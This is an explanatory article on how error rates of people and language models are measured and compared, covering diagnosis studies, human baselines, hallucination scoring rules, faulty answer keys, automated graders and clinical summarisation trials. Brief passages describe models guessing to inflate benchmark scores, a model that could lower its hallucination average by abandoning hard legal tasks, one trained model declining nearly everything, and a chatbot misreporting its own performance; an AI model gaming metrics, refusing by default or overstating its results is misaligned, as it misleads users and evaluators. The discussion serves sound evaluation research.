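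The physicians could not use search engines, language models or other online sources of medical information. The rule made sense because the cases are online and a search could have turned up the answers. But Nori and colleagues acknowledge that doctors normally consult guidelines, textbooks and other doctors. All 21 physicians were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and in practice they might have referred many of these patients to specialists. The cases included no healthy patients, so the study couldn't measure how often doctors or models diagnose a disease that isn't there. Nori and colleagues also ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or with a whole hospital team.

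Two other features of the study may have widened the gap. The physicians had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they averaged 11.8 minutes per case. The setup that scored 85.5% ran several simulated panels and combined their conclusions, while each physician worked alone. The panels can't be the main explanation, though, because o3 did nearly as well without one.

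The models may also have had more information. On its own, o3 ordered an average of $7,850 in visits and tests per case, compared with $2,963 for the physicians. But a cheaper setting of Microsoft's system got 79.9% of cases right for about $2,400 each, so ordering more tests can't explain much of its lead over the physicians either.

Nobody has rerun the study with the same doctors and their usual references, so we don't know how much the ban affected their accuracy. Textbooks alone probably wouldn't close a gap of nearly 60 percentage points, though a specialist in the right field might on some cases. The study is good evidence that models can diagnose rare and difficult diseases more accurately than a generalist working alone, but it doesn't show that they make fewer diagnostic errors than the health system that generalist works in.

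### Matched conditions

One remedy is to test people and models under the same conditions, with the same instructions, practice examples, time, tools and feedback. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) takes a broader idea, the "species-fair" comparison, from research on infants and animals. Babies know that things fall, but their poor control of their hands hides this knowledge when they drop their toys. Psychologists can detect it by showing them objects, because babies stare longer at one that floats without support than at one resting on a surface.

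Removing a handicap doesn't always change the result. A chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky grew up with a human family and was taught American Sign Language, because a chimpanzee's vocal tract may be unsuited to speaking English. Nim picked up some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which is better evidence of a real difference in language ability than a chimpanzee's failure to speak.

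Firestone recommends three ways of making a comparison between people and machines fairer:

1. Put humanlike limits on the machine. Human vision is sharp only at the center, for instance, while a program may receive a picture that is equally sharp everywhere.
2. Put machinelike limits on people, such as making them choose from the program's fixed list of labels.
3. Give each a version of the task that suits it, as Nim's teachers did.

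The first two make conditions more alike, but the third deliberately makes them different, so insisting on identical conditions can make a test unfair.

Preparation is the clearest example of why people and models should be tested under matching conditions. In the dispute over nested sentences, people's lead over the models disappeared once Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt. Those examples were only roughly equivalent to the training people had received, and the same examples may help models and people by different amounts. But a researcher who saw only the original comparison would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which made fewer errors after some preparation.

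Matching how people and models give their answers is harder. Millière and Rathkopf describe two ways in which Hu and Frank tested models' grammar. In the first, they asked the model which of two sentences was better English, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and had it reply with 1 or 2. In the second, they checked which sentence the model assigned the higher probability. The second method often gave better results, but it can't be used on people. Millière and Rathkopf treat the question-and-answer format as an auxiliary factor that hides the model's grammatical ability. But if someone wants to use the model as a proofreader, that format may be close to the actual job, and the lower score is more useful.

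In the diagnostic study, the models could only ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis, so like the doctors, they couldn't look anything up. This restriction hurt the doctors more, because a model can draw on the vast amount of medical writing it was trained on in a way that no doctor can. A test of who will make fewer errors at work should give the doctor references and colleagues, and the model any search tools in the product, because those are the conditions patients will face, even though they are unequal.

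### Proposals for better baselines

*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that researchers have been very skeptical of machine scores but have paid little attention to how the people were chosen and scored. Two recent proposals try to correct this, one by specifying whom to test and the other what to report.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for measuring how close AI is to human abilities. Burnell and colleagues divide thinking into ten faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning, and propose to test each one with several tasks that models haven't seen before. A large group of people would do the same tasks with the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. The group would be a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished high school or its equivalent.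 Burnell and colleagues want a wide range of people, but they also want to measure knowledge and skills that usually develop through formal education.

Each system's rank on each faculty would then be the percentage of people it outperforms. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues prefer this to requiring a system to beat the best person, because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

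Ranking a model against a representative sample of adults is a big improvement on an unexplained "human baseline", and it suits questions about general ability. It is much less useful for deciding whether a person or a model should do a job. A sample of 1,000 adults would include a handful of doctors at most, so a model that outscored 99% of the sample at diagnosis could still be worse than every doctor in it. A percentile also isn't an error rate, since a model can beat nearly everyone at a task that nearly everyone gets wrong. Burnell and colleagues say that their tests can't replace trials of a system in the setting where people will use it.

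They want to test each AI system as a whole, including any built-in tools, but psychologists usually restrict the tools that people can use in tests. A model with a built-in calculator would then be compared with people doing sums in their heads, unless the people get calculators too. Their rule about equal access to tools should prevent this, but only if researchers count built-in tools as tools.

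The other proposal is a reporting standard called STREAM. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote it for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, after consulting 23 experts. Developers often compare models with human experts in such tests, and McCaslin and colleagues want them to state:

- how many people took part, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them
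- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty, and any differences between the human test and the model's test
- how much time and which resources they had, how long they actually spent on a typical question, and what gave them a reason to try hard

A developer without a human baseline should explain why. Collecting one might be illegal, too expensive, or pointless because earlier models already do far better than experts. If the reason is expense, a rough estimate of the cost would help. The developer should then offer another point of comparison, such as a threshold set by a panel of experts or the score of a more capable model. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing models only with other models can hide how capable all of them have become. GDPval's move from win rates against experts to ratings against other models has the same drawback.

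A weak human baseline makes a model look more dangerous than it is in safety testing and more useful than it is in advertising. The same list of facts would help a reader spot either problem. But STREAM covers only how developers report their tests, so a developer could follow it fully and still use a bad baseline. If the SuperGLUE paper had followed it, readers would at least have seen that the human score on BoolQ was based on 100 questions.

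### Cost and motivation

Good human baselines are expensive because they take many hours of work. Nori and colleagues collected 764 diagnoses at 11.8 minutes each, or about 150 hours of physicians' time. Having all 21 physicians attempt all 304 cases would have taken more than 1,250 hours and, at an assumed $150 an hour, cost about $190,000. Running the AI cost about 15 cents a case, or less than $50 for the full set. IBM's careful transcripts covered less than four hours of recordings, but they took between 150 and 180 hours of work, including the checking, if each of the three transcribers worked at the pace that Saon and colleagues estimated.

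Researchers can reasonably save money by testing people on a sample of the items, provided they also score the models on that sample and report the uncertainty. Scoring the models on the same 100 BoolQ questions that people answered would have added almost nothing to SuperGLUE's cost. Developers can also compare many models against one expensive human baseline for as long as the test stays in use.

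People who are paid to take a test may still not try hard. Among the SuperGLUE tasks on which machines outscored people, the gaps were largest on MultiRC, where the pay is unknown, and ReCoRD, where it was $3.60 an hour. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay was partly to blame. That is plausible, but the tasks differed in many other ways, and MultiRC also had errors in its answer key. Isolating the effect of pay would require an experiment in which people do the same task for different pay.

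Paying people a bonus for every right answer may bring out their best performance, which is useful for studying human ability, but it can make a test less realistic. An employee who has typed invoices all afternoon gets no such bonus, and their mistakes end up in the accounts. Xiong and colleagues avoided this problem by including the test calls in an ordinary week's work. The transcribers didn't know they were being compared with a machine, so they presumably worked as hard as usual.

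Declerck and colleagues also ask researchers to publish each participant's answers and explain how they recruited, trained and paid the participants. A reader could use the answers to calculate the average score, the best individual's score or the majority vote, and choose the one that matches the people who would otherwise do the work.

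## How errors, omissions and refusals to answer are counted

Researchers who publish every answer still have to decide how to count them. Different ways of counting the same answers can produce very different error rates, and can change whether language models or people have the lower rate.

OpenAI's SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, each with one correct answer, that the company picked to be hard for GPT-4. Kalai and colleagues give the results for two small models. o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%.

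| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right, as a share of all questions | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 75% | 26% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions it answered | 76% | 54% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions it didn't get right | 99% | 33% |

A company could report any of the last three rows as a hallucination rate. o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but gpt-5-thinking-mini has the lower error rate in all three rows, by 22 percentage points in one and about 66 in another. A user who checks every answer might prefer o4-mini for its few extra correct ones, while a user who acts on answers without checking them should prefer gpt-5-thinking-mini.

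### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Most tests rank models by accuracy, which Kalai and colleagues argue rewards guessing. A guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" never earns one. Over thousands of questions, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Connecting a model to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess can still earn a point when the search finds nothing useful.

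"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores each reply from 1 to 10, but an admission of not knowing may still score lower than a passable answer that contains a hallucination. The paper therefore argues that new hallucination tests are unlikely to change much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

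Their remedy comes from school exams. India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, and earlier versions of the American SAT took points away for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Someone whose chance of being right is p can then expect to score

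p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, at t = 0.75 it costs 3, and at t = 0.9 it costs 9. (The paper gives the cost at 0.75 as 2, which must be a slip.)

At t = 0.5, o4-mini's SimpleQA score is 24 − 75 = −51 per 100 questions, and gpt-5-thinking-mini's is 22 − 26 = −4. The order reverses, but both models do worse than a program that answers "I don't know" to every question, which scores 0. o4-mini scores higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.04 points.

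This is a little unfair to both models, because their instructions didn't mention a penalty and they might have declined more questions if the instructions had. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the instructions to state the threshold. They also argue that if the threshold is hidden, no single model can be best, since a model that usually answers does better under a light penalty and one that often abstains does better under a heavy penalty. They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does in real use, which varies too much for a general test. The rule also requires a marker to call every response right, wrong or an abstention, even one like "Sometime in autumn", which is a true and fairly useful answer to a question about Adam Kalai's birthday.

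### Whether models follow a stated threshold

A stated threshold only helps if models act on it. Kalai and colleagues later tested the rule on four frontier models. According to the summary in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), the models declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored lower than they would have by always declining.

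Moon's own experiments tested much smaller open models on 1,000 short factual questions, using one version from each of three stages of four training recipes. At a threshold of t = 0.75, all 12 versions scored lower than they would have by always declining. Moon then added a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". On half of the questions, this raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models declined slightly less often at the higher threshold.

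So the wording affected the models' choices, while the number had little effect. Some choices were inconsistent with any fixed set of beliefs, such as declining a question at a low threshold and answering it at a higher one. In one version, this kind of inconsistency occurred on 40% of the questions. Moon concludes that a high abstention rate is not evidence that a model is following the rule. These results are also a reason to doubt any abstention rate published without the exact prompt.

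Models seem to have some measure of their own uncertainty. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o's measured confidence predicted when it would decline a multiple-choice question far better than the question's difficulty did. But Moon cites a test in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the threshold stated in the prompt was only 10%. A model can have a rough measure of its confidence and still not compare it with the stated threshold.

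Training may fix this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method for teaching models to behave differently at different thresholds, and describes an earlier attempt that failed. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further and trains models to flag individual doubtful claims within an answer. Such training can be fragile. In Moon's attempt, one model learned to decline nearly everything at t = 0.75, but answered more than 90% of the questions when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt.

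### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience quiz is the best-known test that penalizes wrong answers. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A language model wrote them from academic and industry sources. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1, from October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy, leaving 3,000. Models answer without tools, and Artificial Analysis publishes no human scores.

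In version 1.1, Artificial Analysis kept its definition of the hallucination rate, which leaves correct answers out of the total. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 8 wrong and declines 2 therefore has a rate of 80%, while one that gets 40 right, gets 18 wrong and declines 42 has a rate of 30%. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining when it doesn't have the right answer. This is useful to know, but a rate of 80% doesn't mean that four in five of the model's answers are false.

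Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.5. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

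The remaining figures for Carbon and Fable 5.1 follow from the published ones, give or take a point or two:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Partly right or declined | about 37% | about 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Carbon scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one, and otherwise Fable 5.1 scores higher.

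Journalists have trouble with these figures too. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives Carbon a rate close to the one Artificial Analysis lists for Argon.

Models have improved quickly on this test. When it came out, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), and the best net score was 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on Artificial Analysis' original version. Artificial Analysis doesn't think every test should penalize failed attempts, because in programming, for example, an attempt that might not work can still be useful.

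How it combines these numbers is also a choice. Its overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy on the quiz a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. A model that declined every question would get the full 5% for avoiding hallucination and nothing for accuracy, the same total as a model that answered every question and got half of them right.

A model can also decline because its developer has restricted a subject. When Claude Fable 5 declined such questions, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that this happened on 9% of the quiz, and it counted the substitute's answers in the score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that another testing company, Vals AI, published two scores for Fable 5, one including the substitute's answers and one treating every refusal as a failure. The first score is the better guide for customers,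 because they get the substitute's answer. The same choice arises when scoring people. A family doctor who refers a patient to a specialist has declined to answer, but the patient may still get the right diagnosis.

### Claims, whole responses and omissions

Most real work is longer than a quiz answer, so its error rate depends on whether one counts wrong claims or texts that contain at least one. If 1% of a writer's claims are wrong and the errors are independent, a text with 40 claims has a 1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33% chance of containing at least one error. The chance is about 10% with 10 claims and 63% with 100.

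Errors usually aren't independent, because one misread date can make several sentences wrong. In 100 reports of 40 claims each, a 1% error rate means 40 false claims. These would affect about 33 reports if they were independent, but at most ten if they always came in groups of four within the same report. Converting the error rate per claim into the share of reports with an error therefore requires knowing how the errors cluster.

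The unit of counting also matters when comparing people with models. Suppose a model's answer to a customer contains 30 claims, an employee's contains six, and the model and the employee each get 1% of their claims wrong. About 26% of the model's answers would then contain an error, compared with about 6% of the employee's. Counting flawed answers would make the employee look much more careful, although the difference comes entirely from the length of the answers.

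OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025), the safety and performance report released with the model, reports errors both by claim and by response. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5's share of false claims was 65% lower than the older o3's, and its share of responses with at least one major factual error was 78% lower. Without reasoning, the reductions compared with GPT-4o were 26% and 44%. The share of false claims includes minor errors, so the two measures differ in the severity of the errors they count as well as in unit.

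In Harvey LAB-AA, a current legal test, models write memos, deposition summaries and other documents for 120 tasks. Artificial Analysis publishes both the average number of hallucinations per task and a much stricter pass rate. To pass, a document must meet every item on a checklist, typically about 55 items, and contain no serious hallucination. A model that met each item 99% of the time, independently, would meet all 55 only about 58% of the time.

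The hallucination check counts statements that contradict the case file or have no basis in it, but it excludes citations of case law and statutes. It therefore wouldn't count an invented precedent, which is probably the most notorious error that lawyers have made with chatbots. Tasks that a model abandons score zero on the checklist but are left out of the average number of hallucinations, so a model could lower that average by abandoning the cases where it would have hallucinated.

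Counting false claims also misses omissions. Suppose a deposition summary should cover 20 points. A paralegal covers all 20 and gets one wrong, while a model covers ten and gets them all right. The paralegal's error rate is 5% of claims and the model's is 0%, but the model's summary omits half of what the lawyer needs. The checklist in Harvey LAB-AA would reveal the omissions. Speech researchers solved this problem long ago by including missing words in the word error rate, but they have a reference transcript that lists every word. For a summary, someone first has to decide what it should contain.

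Artificial Analysis has another test, made up of 80 data-analysis questions, in which a model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly on all five attempts. Artificial Analysis reasons that an analyst is useful only if nobody has to recheck the answers. A model that is right 90% of the time on every question would score 59% under this rule. Human baselines almost never include repeated attempts, because people remember the questions.

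### Wrong answer keys

All these rates are accurate only if the answer key is right. Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring Short-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (2024) and checked its key there. Two people had already agreed on each answer. A third person then answered 1,000 of the questions independently and matched the key 94.4% of the time. About half of the mismatches came from that person's mistakes or from the marking, and the rest came from questions that were ambiguous or had different answers on different websites. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty.

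*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten well-known test sets, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema and colleagues, 2024) rechecked a popular multiple-choice exam for language models and estimated that 6.5% of its questions contained an error. Among the virology questions checked, 57% did.

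Errors in 3% of an answer key hardly matter when people score 90% and a model scores 60%, but they matter a great deal when both score about 97%. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 30 of them. A person who answers every question correctly will score 97%, because 30 of their answers won't match the key. A model might also score 97% by giving wrong answers to 15 of the other 970 questions and matching the key's wrong answer on 15 of the faulty ones, which makes 30 errors in total. If it matched the key on 20 of the faulty questions instead, it would score 97.5%, higher than the person, despite making 35 errors.

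If 3% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a score well above 97% is a warning sign, because it requires giving some of the same wrong answers as the key. A model could easily do this if the test and its key had leaked into its training data. People can do it too, when they share a common misconception with whoever wrote the key.

One solution is to clean the tests, as Vendrow and colleagues (2025) did for parts of fifteen benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*. They ran several models on the questions, inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong, and removed or corrected the faulty ones. They called the results "platinum benchmarks". Many of these tests had seemed finished, and the models' remaining errors had been dismissed as noise in the answer key. After the cleaning, the leading models of early 2025 still made mistakes on simple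 tasks such as school arithmetic problems. However, the method misses a faulty question if every model gives the same wrong answer as the key.

### Automated marking

Few people can afford to have humans mark thousands of free-text answers, so language models do most of the marking. They are fairly good at it when the answers are short and factual. Moon checked 240 randomly chosen replies against carefully audited labels, for which another language model served as second rater. The main model grader agreed with the labels on 97.1% of the replies, and a simple text-matching program agreed on 83.8%.

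A marker with 97% agreement can still almost double the apparent error rate when few answers are wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the marker misjudges 3% of right and wrong answers alike. It will catch 29 of the wrong answers but also reject 29 of the 970 right ones, so the apparent error rate will be 5.8% instead of 3%, and half of the answers counted as errors will be correct.

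Abstentions are particularly hard to mark. Moon's model grader counted a reply as an abstention if it gave no real answer, while the text-matching program counted one only if the first sentence contained a phrase such as "I don't know". For one model, the grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the program counted 1%. If Moon had used only the program, most of that model's non-answers would have been counted as errors.

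Longer texts are even harder to mark, because the marker has to pick out the claims before judging them. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI had people check the claims its automated grader extracted. They agreed with the grader about whether a claim was factual only 75% of the time. Staff who looked into the disagreements concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. If so, human checking would have made the model look more accurate than it was.

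Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, avoided most disputes about the truth by asking 29 models about his own life. The best automated judges reached an F1 score of 0.93 at spotting hallucinations he had already identified. F1 is 1 when a judge finds every hallucination and raises no false alarms. Few topics have an expert who knows all the answers, so this score is probably close to the best case for automated judging.

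A change in grading can also change scores. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated several of its tests in August 2026, the same models scored slightly higher because the grading had become more robust. Human answers marked under the old grader would have needed remarking before anyone could compare their scores with the new ones.

### How often people decline and overclaim

People also change their behavior when the marking changes. Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, gave people practice questions from the SAT. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers, but people began to skip questions when there was a small one, and women skipped more than men who knew the material equally well. So people's scores under a penalty, like models' scores, partly measure how readily they guess.

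Smeets and colleagues showed in false-memory experiments that the wording of a question affects people, as it does Moon's models. A fair comparison therefore needs the same wording for both, including the same invitation to say "I don't know".

OpenAI's BrowseComp is one of the few tests with human results that separate wrong answers from abstentions. It contains 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. Wei and colleagues report in *BrowseComp* (2025) that people attempted 1,255 of them without AI assistance and could give up on a question after two hours. They gave up on 888 and answered 367, and 317 of those answers matched the answer key. Of the questions they attempted, they got 25% right and 4% wrong, and gave up on 71%.

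OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent built for this kind of search, got 51.5% right, about twice the human figure. With t = 0.5, people score 25 − 4 = 21 per 100 questions, while Deep Research scores 51.5 − 48.5 = 3 if it answered every question. By July 2025 OpenAI's ChatGPT agent had reached 68.9%, which would give it 38 points at the same threshold even if all its other answers were wrong. With t = 0.75, people would score 13 and ChatGPT agent would score −24 if it never declined to answer. Models have improved since then, but a new accuracy figure alone can't show whether they have passed people at the higher threshold, because it doesn't separate wrong answers from refusals.

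The people in that study had a good reason to stop after two hours of fruitless searching, so they may have been more cautious than people usually are. Wei and colleagues also found that models with web access were worse calibrated than models without it, perhaps because finding a plausible page made them more confident in wrong answers. Wei and colleagues didn't report how confident the people were.

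*Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared the confidence of people and four chatbots. Both groups predicted football games and Oscar winners, answered trivia questions and identified sketches from a drawing game. They estimated how well they would do before each task and how well they had done after it. Both tended to be overconfident, and the chatbots' confidence was overall about as accurate as people's. People usually adjusted their estimates after doing the task, but some of the chatbots didn't. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified more than 14. Those chatbots are now old, and current models may not make the same mistake.

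## Studies that tested people and models on the same work

The most useful evidence for choosing between a person and a model comes from matched comparisons, in which both do the same work and reviewers mark it by the same rules. Researchers have run a number of these on professional work, mainly in medicine, and in the better ones the reviewers don't know who wrote what. Results differ on who makes fewer errors. The studies count different kinds of errors, and the people tested range from doctors on a busy ward to doctors writing notes specially for a study.

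### Hospital discharge summaries

When a patient leaves a hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary for whoever takes over the patient's care. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams et al., 2025) examined summaries for 100 stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, wrote the narrative part of each summary from the notes that staff had written during the stay. Twenty-two physicians compared its version with the one a physician had written at the time, without knowing which was which. Fourteen of them also checked both versions against the notes for errors, with two physicians reviewing each patient.

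| Average number per summary | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |

The margin of error on the totals is about ±0.5 for the model and ±0.4 for the physicians, so the model clearly made more errors. The difference in hallucinations could be due to chance. A hospital that looked only at hallucinations would have judged the model at least as reliable as its doctors, even though the model made 60% more errors and left out twice as much.

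Reviewers also rated the potential for harm from 0 to 7, where 4 means possible permanent harm. The average error had about the same potential for harm whether it came from the model (1.35) or the physicians (1.34). Because the model made more errors, its summaries had a higher overall harm score than the physicians' (0.84 against 0.36), though even a score of 1 means only passing anxiety or discomfort. Six of the model's errors and five of the physicians' scored 4 or higher, and 10 of those 11 were omissions.

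The count of physicians' hallucinations may be too high. Unlike the model, a doctor who had treated the patient might have known something true that wasn't in the notes, and a reviewer checking the summary against the notes would have marked it as invented. The model wrote more concisely than the physicians, so a prompt that asked for more detail might have reduced its omissions. The study excluded long stays, which are the hardest to summarize.

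A newer Dutch study, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, found much the same pattern. In April 2025, it tested a tool built into a hospital's record system. Eight clinicians scored 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which ones the tool had written. The median completeness score was 4.5 out of 5 for the tool and 5 for the physicians. The median correctness score was 5 for both, with no significant difference.

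The reviewers fully trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the tool's, with margins of error of roughly 2 and 4 percentage points for 292 pairs. They rejected 3.1% of the tool's summaries outright. The main weakness is that the study used ratings instead of counting errors, and the median rating can be 5 even if a few summaries contain dangerous mistakes.

Omissions were also the most common fault in a 2026 pilot at Stanford, which used reasoning models, according to epocrates. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* reports that physicians' feedback on 100 summaries mentioned omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. Those figures come without a comparison to physician-written summaries, so they don't show whether the newer models now do as well as doctors.

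### Shorter clinical texts

The results of an older, often-cited study favored the model. In *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (2023, published in Nature Medicine in 2024), Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues had GPT-4 condense the findings of radiology reports, shorten patients' questions, and turn hospital progress notes into lists of problems, with worked examples in the prompt. Ten physicians compared its summaries of 100 texts per task with summaries by medical experts, without knowing which were which.

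| Share of summaries with the error | GPT-4 | Medical experts |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (information that the text doesn't support) | 5% | 12% |
| Factual inaccuracy (a fact from the text changed) | 2% | 4% |
| Misreading of something ambiguous | 6% | 9% |

If these are shares of all 300 texts, the gap in hallucinations is too large to be due to chance, but the other two gaps could be. The physicians also found GPT-4's summaries more complete on all three jobs, though they weren't significantly longer. In a separate review of potential harm, the experts' summaries were rated slightly worse for the likelihood of harm (14% against 12%) and its extent (22% against 16%).

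One of the medical experts made up a urinary tract infection that appeared nowhere in the patient's notes, and a physician who came across it assumed that the model had invented it. The experts also mixed up left and right in radiology reports, a mistake GPT-4 avoided.

Van Veen and colleagues found that the model left out less than the experts, and Williams and colleagues found that it left out more. The most likely reason is that the texts in the first study were shorter, which gave the model less to overlook. The progress notes in that study averaged about 1,000 tokens and the radiology findings were far shorter, while the text for one hospital stay in the second could run to 31,000. The experts in Van Veen and colleagues' study had the same disadvantage as the San Francisco physicians, since many wrote their summaries during ordinary care and may have known things that weren't in the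 text.

### AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the note for the patient's record. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, tested a scribe sold by the company Suki on recordings of 97 visits from October 2024. Physicians who had not been at the visits wrote notes from the same recordings and transcripts. Two clinicians then reviewed each pair of notes without knowing which one the AI had written.

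Reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians' (p = 0.01, so chance alone would rarely produce such a gap). The physicians' notes also scored higher for accuracy, at 4.13 out of 5 against 3.98. The scribe's notes scored higher for thoroughness, at 4.22 against 3.80, and reviewers preferred them 47% of the time, against 39% for the physicians'. The study didn't rate potential harm.

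Some of the researchers worked for Suki, which makes the unfavorable result on hallucinations easier to believe. But the scribe's notes were wordier, so the gap in errors per claim may have been smaller than the gap between 31% and 20%. A bigger problem is that a single physician wrote all the comparison notes in each specialty, so the human error rate comes from five people. In obstetrics and gynecology, one reviewer preferred the physician's note 88% of the time, while in cardiology one preferred the scribe's 70% of the time.

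Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration published a broader test in April 2026. Actors played patients in five primary care visits, and 11 AI scribes and three clinicians wrote a note on each, according to The Hospitalist. Six raters per visit scored the notes on ten qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and freedom from hallucination.

UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the clinicians' notes scored higher than the AI scribes' on every visit. The largest gap was on a visit about back pain, where the clinicians averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the scribes 20.3. Background noise and medical masks widened the gap, and two visits included accented speech, according to NEJM Clinician. Clinics have all of these conditions, so including them was reasonable, but with only five visits,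 one bad recording can change the average a lot. The scores also combine errors with style, and contracts with the vendors prevented the researchers from comparing individual products, some of which may have done much better than the average.

The clinicians in that study wrote their notes without other patients waiting. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared an AI scribe's notes with notes clinicians had written in their normal practice, and the scribe scored higher, 37.1 out of 40 against 34.6. Its notes were more thorough (4.56 out of 5 against 3.94) and slightly less accurate (4.67 against 4.83). Eighteen pairs of notes are too few to establish much, and the difference in accuracy could easily be chance. Still, busy clinicians may plausibly leave out more than clinicians writing for a study, just as Microsoft's routine transcribers dropped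 more words than IBM's hand-picked ones.

A hospital that already pays people to take notes would want to compare AI scribes with human scribes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of the research, describes a study by Morey and colleagues of 710 emergency visits. In that study, notes made with Abridge's AI scribe were about as good as human scribes' notes for adults but worse for children.

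All these studies of scribes assessed the scribe's draft, which doctors are supposed to correct before it goes into the record. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, told The Hospitalist that nobody has yet studied the edited notes.

### Data for systematic reviews

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, such as whether a drug works, and combines their results. The reviewers screen thousands of papers for relevance, then copy data such as doses, group sizes and outcomes from the ones they keep. A wrong or missing number can change the review's conclusion.

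*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of extracting data in six ongoing reviews. People did all the work in one, while in the other, one of Anthropic's Claude models (2.1, 3 Opus or 3.5 Sonnet) made a first attempt and a person checked it. Adjudicators marked 9,341 items from 63 studies without knowing which method had produced them.

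| | Claude plus a human checker | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Items with an error | 9.0% (8.4% to 9.6%) | 11.0% (10.4% to 11.7%) |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% (2.2% to 2.8%) | 2.7% (2.4% to 3.1%) |
| Data found, as a share of what was there | 89.4% | 86.5% |
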